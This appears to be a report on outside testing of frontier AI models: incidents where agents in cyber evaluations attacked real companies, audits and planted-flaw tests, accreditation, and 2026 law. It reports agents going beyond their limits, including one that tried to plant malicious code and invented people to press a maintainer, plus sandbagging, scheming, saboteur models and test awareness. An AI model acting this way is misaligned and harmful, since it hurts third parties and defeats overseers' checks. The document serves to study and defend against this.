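AISI's case was different because it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

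| Tester | Developer | Internet access | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Anthropic | By mistake | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts |
| Irregular | OpenAI, Meta and Google | By mistake | Irregular told the affected developers in late July |
| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Deliberate | AISI's security team, from unusual outgoing data |

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. Irregular was slower, telling the developers about two months after Google's breaches happened.

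### What the models' behaviour adds

Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational than alignment failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

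Anyone who reads transcripts can make this mistake. Re-running a case with one fact changed is a better method, but the evaluator needs access to the model as well as the transcripts.

In most of the re-runs, the research model carried on. This weakens the comfort Anthropic had taken in July from the model having stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. Google similarly emphasised that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini had already entered the companies' systems before it stopped, and three cases are too few to show that it would reliably stop.

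The tests also made bad behaviour more likely. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts so that the task appeared impossible unless the agent went outside the exercise, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems Claude could attack. Testers can easily fix these faults without waiting for anyone to solve alignment.

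### What the testers changed

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It also promised more manual checks and a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that the company also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google worked with Irregular on the changes.

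Critics thought Irregular's public account was too vague. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". One of The Record's criticisms seems mistaken, since Irregular says in its post that it made sure the affected parties were notified. But Woodward's complaint is fair. AISI published the number of runs, the models and the times of detection, so other evaluators can learn much more from its incident.

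Some tests need internet access, as Irregular argues, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. But an evaluator can often copy the necessary tools and web pages into the sandbox, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. The companies that the models attacked had not agreed to take part, so evaluators should accept some loss of realism to protect companies like them. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action during a run.

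Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. By late August, METR had also done a first check of its own evaluations and found no evidence that an agent had attacked a third party.

### METR's own security

Attackers also have reason to target evaluators, who can access unreleased models and models without safeguards. METR had two such incidents in 2026 and described both in unusual detail.

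In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, using a largely AI-written application. A fault silently switched off the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker took a key for public models from the machine and used about $600,000 of METR's credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner because very heavy usage and strange error messages were normal, and because the credits were free and had no spending limit.

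In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for flaws in its public services. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw.

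Neither incident seems to have exposed a developer's secrets, partly because METR keeps its most sensitive data behind internal barriers. The researcher in the first incident had no access to that data, but in the second incident the barriers were flawed, and METR was lucky in who found the flaw. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead, added spending alerts to keys where possible, and begun reviewing applications before staff put them online.

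### A containment and security checklist

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The checklist combines these practices with lessons from the other incidents and some further precautions. Anthropic says a prompt should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured.

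| Precaution | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox connects only to the model, and the keys stay outside it. | Try to reach several outside addresses from inside the sandbox before every evaluation. |
| The sandbox can withstand the model under test. | Have the model try to escape, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, while a person watches. |
| The task is possible by the intended route. | Have a person or a script complete it in the final environment. |
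| Fictional names don't belong to anyone real. | Search for them again before each run, or register the domains first. |
| The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. | Have the developer and the evaluator both approve the exact prompt and network settings in writing. |
| A live monitor reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and can stop the run. | Stage a harmless breach and time the response. |
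| Someone on duty can stop every run without asking permission. | Rehearse at night and at weekends, with a target of one hour. |
| Complete logs are stored where the agents can't alter them. | Compare the number of transcripts with the number of runs. |
| A written plan covers whom to tell after an incident, including victims. | Keep current contacts for developers, hosting companies and the police. |
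| Sensitive results and public services run on separate systems. | Pay outside specialists to try to get from one to the other. |
| Keys expire quickly, allow as little as possible and have spending alerts. | Search staff machines and personal cloud accounts for stray keys. |
| Staff can't put an application online without a security review. | Scan the internet regularly for services that nobody approved. |

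## Checking that a red team is competent

Good containment keeps a test from hurting anyone, but it doesn't show that the testers can find what they are looking for. A team's report that it found no danger can look exactly the same whether the model is safe or the team is weak.

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. A strong team detects 90% of serious flaws and a weak team detects 30%. Neither team raises false alarms, and both report that they found nothing. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the model is flawed after a clean report:

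chance of a flaw = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the team's detection rate.

- Strong team: 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%
- Weak team: 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 14.9%

Readers should be almost certain after the strong team's report, but the weak team's should barely change their view. The last column of this table is for a reader who thinks the team is equally likely to be strong or weak.

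| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a strong team's clean report | After a weak team's clean report | If the reader can't tell which team it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 41.2% | 28.6% |

A strong team that can't prove its strength therefore wastes much of its work. If a reader starts with an estimate of 20%, the team's report lowers it only to 9.1%, but would lower it to 2.4% if the reader knew the team was strong.

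### Tests with planted flaws

Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic's researchers wrote after examining Claude Opus 4, describes two major challenges for alignment audits. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to tell whether an audit caught the problems, which the paper calls validation.

The most direct way to measure a red team's detection rate is to hide a known flaw in a model and see whether the team finds it, a test researchers call an auditing game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues used one to test whether evaluators can spot sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. Most of the researchers worked at Britain's AISI or at FAR.AI.

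A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag, meaning that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three kept their full ability. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model no more than 50%, and convince a referee that its evidence was clear.

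The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

The false accusations matter as much as the miss. A team that accuses every model will catch every flawed one, but readers can't use its accusations to tell flawed models from clean ones. Such a test should therefore include clean models and score false alarms as well as detections.

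Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one blue team and a handful of models are too few to give reliable rates. Their red team was also trying to deceive the blue team, so its models may have been harder to catch than ones that acquire a flaw by accident. Investigators did better in an earlier game, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

That earlier result comes from a summary in *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, who built a much larger set of planted flaws. They took 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained four versions of a model to show each one. They also trained all 56 models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

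The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A detection rate for one kind of flaw therefore can't be assumed to hold for others. Since nobody knows which planted flaws most resemble those of future models, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds.

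Better tools didn't reliably make the agent a better investigator either. It did worse with tools for examining a model's internals than with the best text-based ones, and one of the internals tools cut its success rate to 22.3% by sending it after false leads. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never used it. A human team might use its tools more sensibly, but an evaluator that advertises deep access should still have to show what it finds with that access.

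Anthropic has tested its own audit in this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent audited models that included three trained to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but an investigator who detects only 37% of such saboteurs would still find all three about 5% of the time. The test was also easy, because the three models had not been trained in concealment.

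A useful examination for a red team needs more flaws than that. Suppose an examiner plants ten flaws and sets a pass mark of seven. If each flaw is detected independently, a team that detects 90% of flaws passes 98.7% of the time, and a team that detects 30% passes 1.1% of the time. The examination would separate the two teams in the Bayes example almost perfectly, but it is poor at finer distinctions, since a team that detects 70% of flaws passes about 65% of the time.

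Taylor et al. and Sheshadri et al. have released their models, so a new organisation can practise on them at little cost. The examination needs unpublished models prepared by someone outside the team. The same method works for other jobs. For example, an examiner could plant a gap in a safeguard against biological misuse, or a weakness in a copy of a monitoring system.

### Second opinions

Two teams can also test each other if they work on the same model without contact. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with six found by both. Team A found six of team B's 10, so its detection rate is about 60%. Team B found six of team A's 12, or 50%. If team A's 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the model has about 20 flaws, and the teams have found 16 of them. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting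 how many in a second catch are marked.

The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second. In practice, both teams will find the obvious flaws, so the estimate overstates the teams' skill and understates the number of undiscovered flaws.

Shared blind spots also make two clean reports weaker evidence that a system has no flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 20% and each team detects 60% of flaws, one clean report lowers that chance to 9.1%. A second clean report lowers it to 3.8% if the teams miss flaws independently, but leaves it at 9.1% if they always miss the same ones.

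The best second team is therefore one that works differently, even if it is slightly weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent records from Petri, an automated tool that puts models through staged conversations. The agent did a little worse overall than with chat alone, at 30.9%. But it recognised models that wrongly defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. It recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. Two teams that recruit from the same employers and use the same software would lose much of the advantage of having a second team.

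Having a second organisation review an assessment takes less work than repeating it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with one review from inside the company and another from METR. They judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible, and METR agreed. METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

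METR distinguishes this kind of review from an assessment in which it would build its own case. A reviewer who starts from someone else's argument can find its flaws but may miss a danger that the argument leaves out. Reviews are most useful alongside random re-checks of test results, like those in the Gujarat experiment.

### What a team should publish

Outsiders can't judge a method they can't see. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, proposes that evaluators disclose at least the following:

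- the purpose of the evaluation and the situations it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the version and settings of the model
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest.

How a team handles statistical uncertainty is an easy test of its basic competence. A team has ignored the margin of error if it ranks a model with 83 correct answers out of 100 below one with 87 without further evidence.

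Evaluators can't publish everything, because successful attack methods and test questions about weapons could help criminals. ISED suggests that evaluators explain how they made and checked such material, and share the details only with vetted recipients such as government institutes. A red team could go further and ask an institute to read its complete attack log and state publicly whether the work was thorough.

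Many evaluators omit even what is safe to publish. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. A reader who doesn't know what access a team had can't tell whether it failed to find a flaw or had no chance to look for it.

Researchers have also tried to establish what a sound evaluation should contain. One method is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, which its researchers were using to inform an ongoing Delphi study on standards. They warn that the review may under-represent newer ideas because it draws on highly cited work.

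A checklist of agreed elements would help readers notice what a red team has left out. But a team could include every element and still stop trying to draw out a dangerous ability two days too soon, so a checklist can't replace testing whether the team can find planted flaws.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A skilled team can also reach correct conclusions about the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Auditors may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier internal model, or test settings the company changes a week later. They may check parts that are safe separately but dangerous together. Or they may find that the public product is secure but miss that thieves could easily reach the model's weights.

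Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit can support. They consider their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, plus some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
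| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
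| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The embedded assessments that began that autumn are similar in length to an AAL-2 audit. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would also cost about as much, based on the earlier rough estimate of $1.2 million. But an AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the company deployed the same model the auditor examined. Readers should check for both steps before grading an assessment AAL-2.

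The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, partly for technical reasons. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for how the company uses its computing power, which is hard to do well. The auditor also needs logs whose origin the company can't fake. At AAL-4, auditors would have to verify the hardware too, and take some of it apart to look for tampering.

The organisational obstacles are at least as large. AAL-3 requires the company to open every process and decision to inspection for years, someone else to pay, and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic for the organisational changes, because in November 2026 Anthropic was still removing most of what METR considered its most informative evidence from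 a public study.

### Accrediting evaluators

Few customers can test a red team with planted flaws themselves, so they would benefit from a body that ran the test and certified the result. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes AI assurance as a young field that doesn't yet provide the infrastructure of trust AI needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) looks to established professions such as medicine and law, which have long required regular assessment of their members' competence. It also notes that the political climate had turned towards deregulation, which makes a compulsory scheme less likely.

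AEF-1 is the closest thing to a common standard so far, but an incompetent team could meet all of its conditions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum behind AEF-1, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a team of biologists couldn't use its certificate to win work testing for cyberattack risks. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit, but the government would give final approval to its standards. State registers and licences for verifiers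 could add legal force to the scheme.

Other industries have already had to decide who is fit to attack or inspect a critical system, and Manheim and his co-authors call it critical for auditors in a new field like AI to draw on their best practices. European finance is a close match because its regulators set rules for external red teams. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, describes how outside specialists should imitate real attackers against a financial institution's live systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for institutions that regulators select, normally at least once every three years. Under DORA, testers must:

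- be highly suitable and reputable
- show expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming
- hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state, or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework
- supply an independent report on how they manage the risks of testing
- carry full professional indemnity insurance, including for misconduct and negligence.

Detailed rules from 2025 normally require an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The firm must also give at least five references from earlier work.

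The requirements for insurance and an independent report on risk would suit AI evaluators well, especially after the containment failures of 2026. The experience requirement would be harder to copy. The field is so young that requiring five years of testing frontier models would exclude almost everyone, so an AI scheme should accept experience in a related profession, such as computer security or virology.

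The financial rules also set requirements for a team's background rather than for how many flaws it finds. This matters less in banking, where penetration testing is an older trade and a successful break-in is easy to recognise. An AI evaluator with excellent references could still miss most concealed misbehaviour, as the blue team's result suggests. Accreditation should therefore require teams to find planted flaws in an unpublished exam for each speciality. The certificate should expire after about a year because models and methods change so quickly.

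An examination also addresses the problem of who checks the inspectors. Inspectors who judge an evaluator's work by reading its files may share its blind spots. An examiner who has planted a flaw knows the right answer, so nobody needs to rely on another expert's opinion.

### What competence can't fix

Planted-flaw tests measure how well a team finds flaws that a model shows when tested, but a model that recognises a test may not show them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that this evaluation awareness has clearly undermined the validity of some evaluation procedures, and that future tests must allow for it.

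Suppose, in the Bayes example, that half of all seriously flawed models would recognise the test and behave well. A team that caught every flaw a model displayed would still catch only half of the flawed models. Its clean report would lower the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 11%, little better than the weak team's 14.9%. Hiring better testers wouldn't help, but different methods might.

Abilities are easier to uncover than intentions, because a red team can train a model on correct answers to a test, but there is no correct answer to train on if the model only intends to misbehave later. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it worked better for measuring an ability than for proving that a model had hidden it. It may also work less well on models that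 are really sandbagging than on models that someone has locked with a password.

Redwood Research argues that people draw stronger conclusions from present alignment assessments than the assessments support. Anthropic's saboteur test illustrates the risk. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The test is not good evidence that Claude has no hidden aims, because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide.

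Developers can also deceive a competent team, as METR admitted about its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report. Skill is little protection if the company withholds the important model or the damaging record. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits therefore can't rule out deliberate fraud.

A clean report can improve a decision even if it supports only a limited claim. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would cost $100 million, and that waiting for a repair would cost $5 million whether or not the model is flawed. Release makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is below 5%. If that chance starts at 20%, a clean report from the strong team lowers it to 2.4%, which justifies release, but one from the weak team lowers it only to 14.9%. The acceptable chance would be far lower for a possible catastrophe, and a single report might never be enough.

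The decision can also differ from one danger to another. If a team has passed a planted-flaw examination in biology and has trained the model to show its full ability, a clean report from that team is good evidence that the model can't give much help with a biological weapon. The same team's failure to find scheming is much weaker evidence that the model isn't scheming, since a scheming model would have reason to hide it. A developer with both results could reasonably relax its biological safeguards a little while continuing to monitor everything the model does inside the company.

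## Making findings count where no law requires them

A report from a competent team reduces risk only if someone acts on it. As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to admit outside testers, or to hold back a model because of what they find. Evaluators therefore depend on others with some power over a developer, such as customers, insurers and the courts.

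### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Date | Legal force | What it means for outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Executive order on advanced AI security | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Tells agencies to design a scheme for government access to models, for up to 30 days |
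| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | None; a bill in committee | Would require annual audits, and continuing outside assessment of the largest developers |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November 2026 | None; a bill in committee | Would require a National Security Agency (NSA) review before release |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Binding | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
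| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | State law | Creates a framework for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | State law | Creates a state registry of AI auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Binding | Makes large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Binding | Mainly requires safety plans and incident reports |
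| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act | Commits signatories to independent external evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

The Accord is one page long and leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC, but nobody can enforce it. Evaluators can still cite it when they ask for access, because Meta and xAI signed it as well as Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the Accord, ITPro notes, but more than two weeks before signing it had already promised to admit evaluators.

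The FRONTIER Act would go much further. It relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check AI companies against safety criteria. The version introduced in July would place more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to retain an IVO, which could see unredacted records at any time.

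The IVO would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A company that ignored a suspension order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

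The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee in September, and it lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it, with new audit requirements for companies whose AI helps build better AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

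The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on third-party auditing, and the summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targeted, so Illinois could have lost its audits before the first one took place. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

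Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so if every member votes, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A founder should plan for at least another year without a federal mandate.

California's two September laws create a framework and a registry that make qualified examiners easier to find, but they don't require anyone to hire one. The EU's code comes closer to requiring outside evaluation. A signatory can still skip it if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search, so a shortage of qualified evaluators weakens the code. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did.

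### The developer's release decision

A developer can act on a finding faster than anyone else. Most frontier developers have a written safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards before release. An outside result matters most when the model is near a threshold, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders repeat the tests when a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability.

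In the best-known case, from May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version, which it said behaved better. But Anthropic had noticed similar problems itself, so the outside finding may not have changed what it did.

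Outsiders can claim more credit for a repair to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In 2025 the American government's testing centre found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Developers are most willing to fix flaws like these, which take little work to repair and would harm their own customers.

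This route faces a harder test when a finding would delay a valuable model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after its own testing found that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The decision shows that a safety finding can stop a launch, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have stopped if an outsider had found the problem and its own staff had disagreed.

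An evaluator can make its findings more likely to count by agreeing with the developer in advance what a result will mean. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model passes half of a set of hacking tasks. The developer measures 46%, and the evaluator, which is better at eliciting the model's abilities, measures 55%. Without a prior agreement, the developer can choose the lower figure. The two sides could agree before testing that the higher figure counts unless the developer publishes its reasons for rejecting it. The developer would still be free to release the model.

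### Public reports

Publication lets other people put pressure on a developer. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by posing as ordinary users planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four platforms sometimes resisted by refusing requests or suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

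GAO ran too few trials in the study for statistical significance and did not compare the platforms. Its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so it is hard to say how much the models added. GAO had good reason to keep its methods secret, but outsiders cannot check the work as a result. The report became public on 18 November, at least five months after the tests, and the developers had released newer models by then.

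The GAO audit had a political effect anyway. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it and was about to become chair of her committee, promised that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would cover AI risks to homeland security. Before designing a test, a private evaluator can copy this part of GAO's approach by finding a reader with some power and asking what that person needs to know.

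Private reports have become more important because the American government publishes less. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials there were also asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff who report to the White House may find it hard to publish a result that embarrasses a company the president has praised.

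### The crash-test precedent

The most successful example of unofficial testing is in car safety. American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still fund it, with no money from carmakers. Insurers pay for injuries and wrecked cars, so they gain when cars become safer.

In 1995 the institute began rating new cars with its own crash test. The government's consumer test crashed the full width of a car's front into a wall. The institute ran each car at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that hit only 40% of its front, which puts more strain on one side of the frame. It rated each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and published the results for buyers. Few early models did well, but eventually almost every new car earned the top rating.

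Once most cars could pass, the institute made the test harder. In 2012 it introduced a crash test that hit only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three were rated good or acceptable. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models in response. No law required these changes. Manufacturers wanted a rating they could advertise, and didn't want their rivals to have a better one.

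The changes also showed how companies can build to a test. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that protected the driver well and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year, and manufacturers strengthened that side too.

The institute could also check its ratings against deaths in real accidents. According to its own analysis, the driver of a car rated good in the 1995 test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than the driver of one rated poor. Careful drivers may choose safer cars, which could explain some of the difference.

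AI evaluators lack several of these advantages. The institute can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the manufacturer's permission, but the most dangerous AI model may be one that a developer uses only internally, so outsiders could not buy access to it. Car buyers want a good rating because it bears on their own safety, while someone who uses a chatbot to write letters gains little from its refusal to help a terrorist, since the victims would mostly be other people. Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to check ratings against past cases. Finally, a set of AI test tasks stops being useful far sooner than a crash barrier does.

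The institute also had the help of federal rules, which already set a minimum standard for every new car, so its ratings only had to encourage manufacturers to exceed it. An evaluator could still copy the institute's methods by running the same test on every public model at its own expense, reporting the results on a simple scale, and replacing the test when most models pass. The surprise passenger-side test is also worth copying, because a developer that has fixed only the tested weakness will do badly on a close variant.

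### Customers, insurers and investors

A large customer can demand an assessment before it signs a contract. The payment-card industry has worked this way for two decades. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a common security standard that requires many businesses handling card data to arrange penetration tests at least once a year. It is enforced mainly through contracts, and a shop that doesn't comply can face fines from its bank or lose the ability to take cards.

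That threat works because a shop can't easily do without cards. An AI customer has less leverage if only two or three models meet its needs, and it mostly cares about failures that would hurt its own business. Governments are better placed because they buy on a large scale and answer to the public. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preserved state rules on procurement while blocking other state audit duties. A state could have refused to buy from a developer that had no outside assessment, even though it couldn't have required the developer to get one. An evaluator that wants to work through procurement should offer purchasing officials a page of sample contract terms, since few of them will know what to ask for.

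Insurers could reward a good assessment with a lower premium. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion of damage and thinks there is a 1% chance of a full claim each year. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If a thorough outside assessment leads to repairs that halve the chance of a claim, the insurer can expect to save $5 million a year, about four times the estimated price of Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI.

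Some insurance of this kind already exists. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. The insurance is aimed at ordinary business losses, such as those caused when an agent leaks customers' data. Catastrophes are much harder to insure. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would lose only $1 billion, so its premium would reflect a hundredth of the harm. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless a customer or a law requires it.

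Investors have a similar interest, since a disaster or a large lawsuit could destroy the value of their shares. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose material risks, and an unfavourable assessment makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know about them. But investors can also make money from a risky model that reaches the market first, and they can lose no more than they invested. An evaluator should send investors its reports but not expect them to stop a profitable release.

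### Courts

A court can order a company to change its conduct and hand over documents. Evaluators' findings can help establish what a developer knew, whether harm was foreseeable, and whether its public claims about safety were true.

All three matter in the case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators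 but disclosed only 27 publicly.

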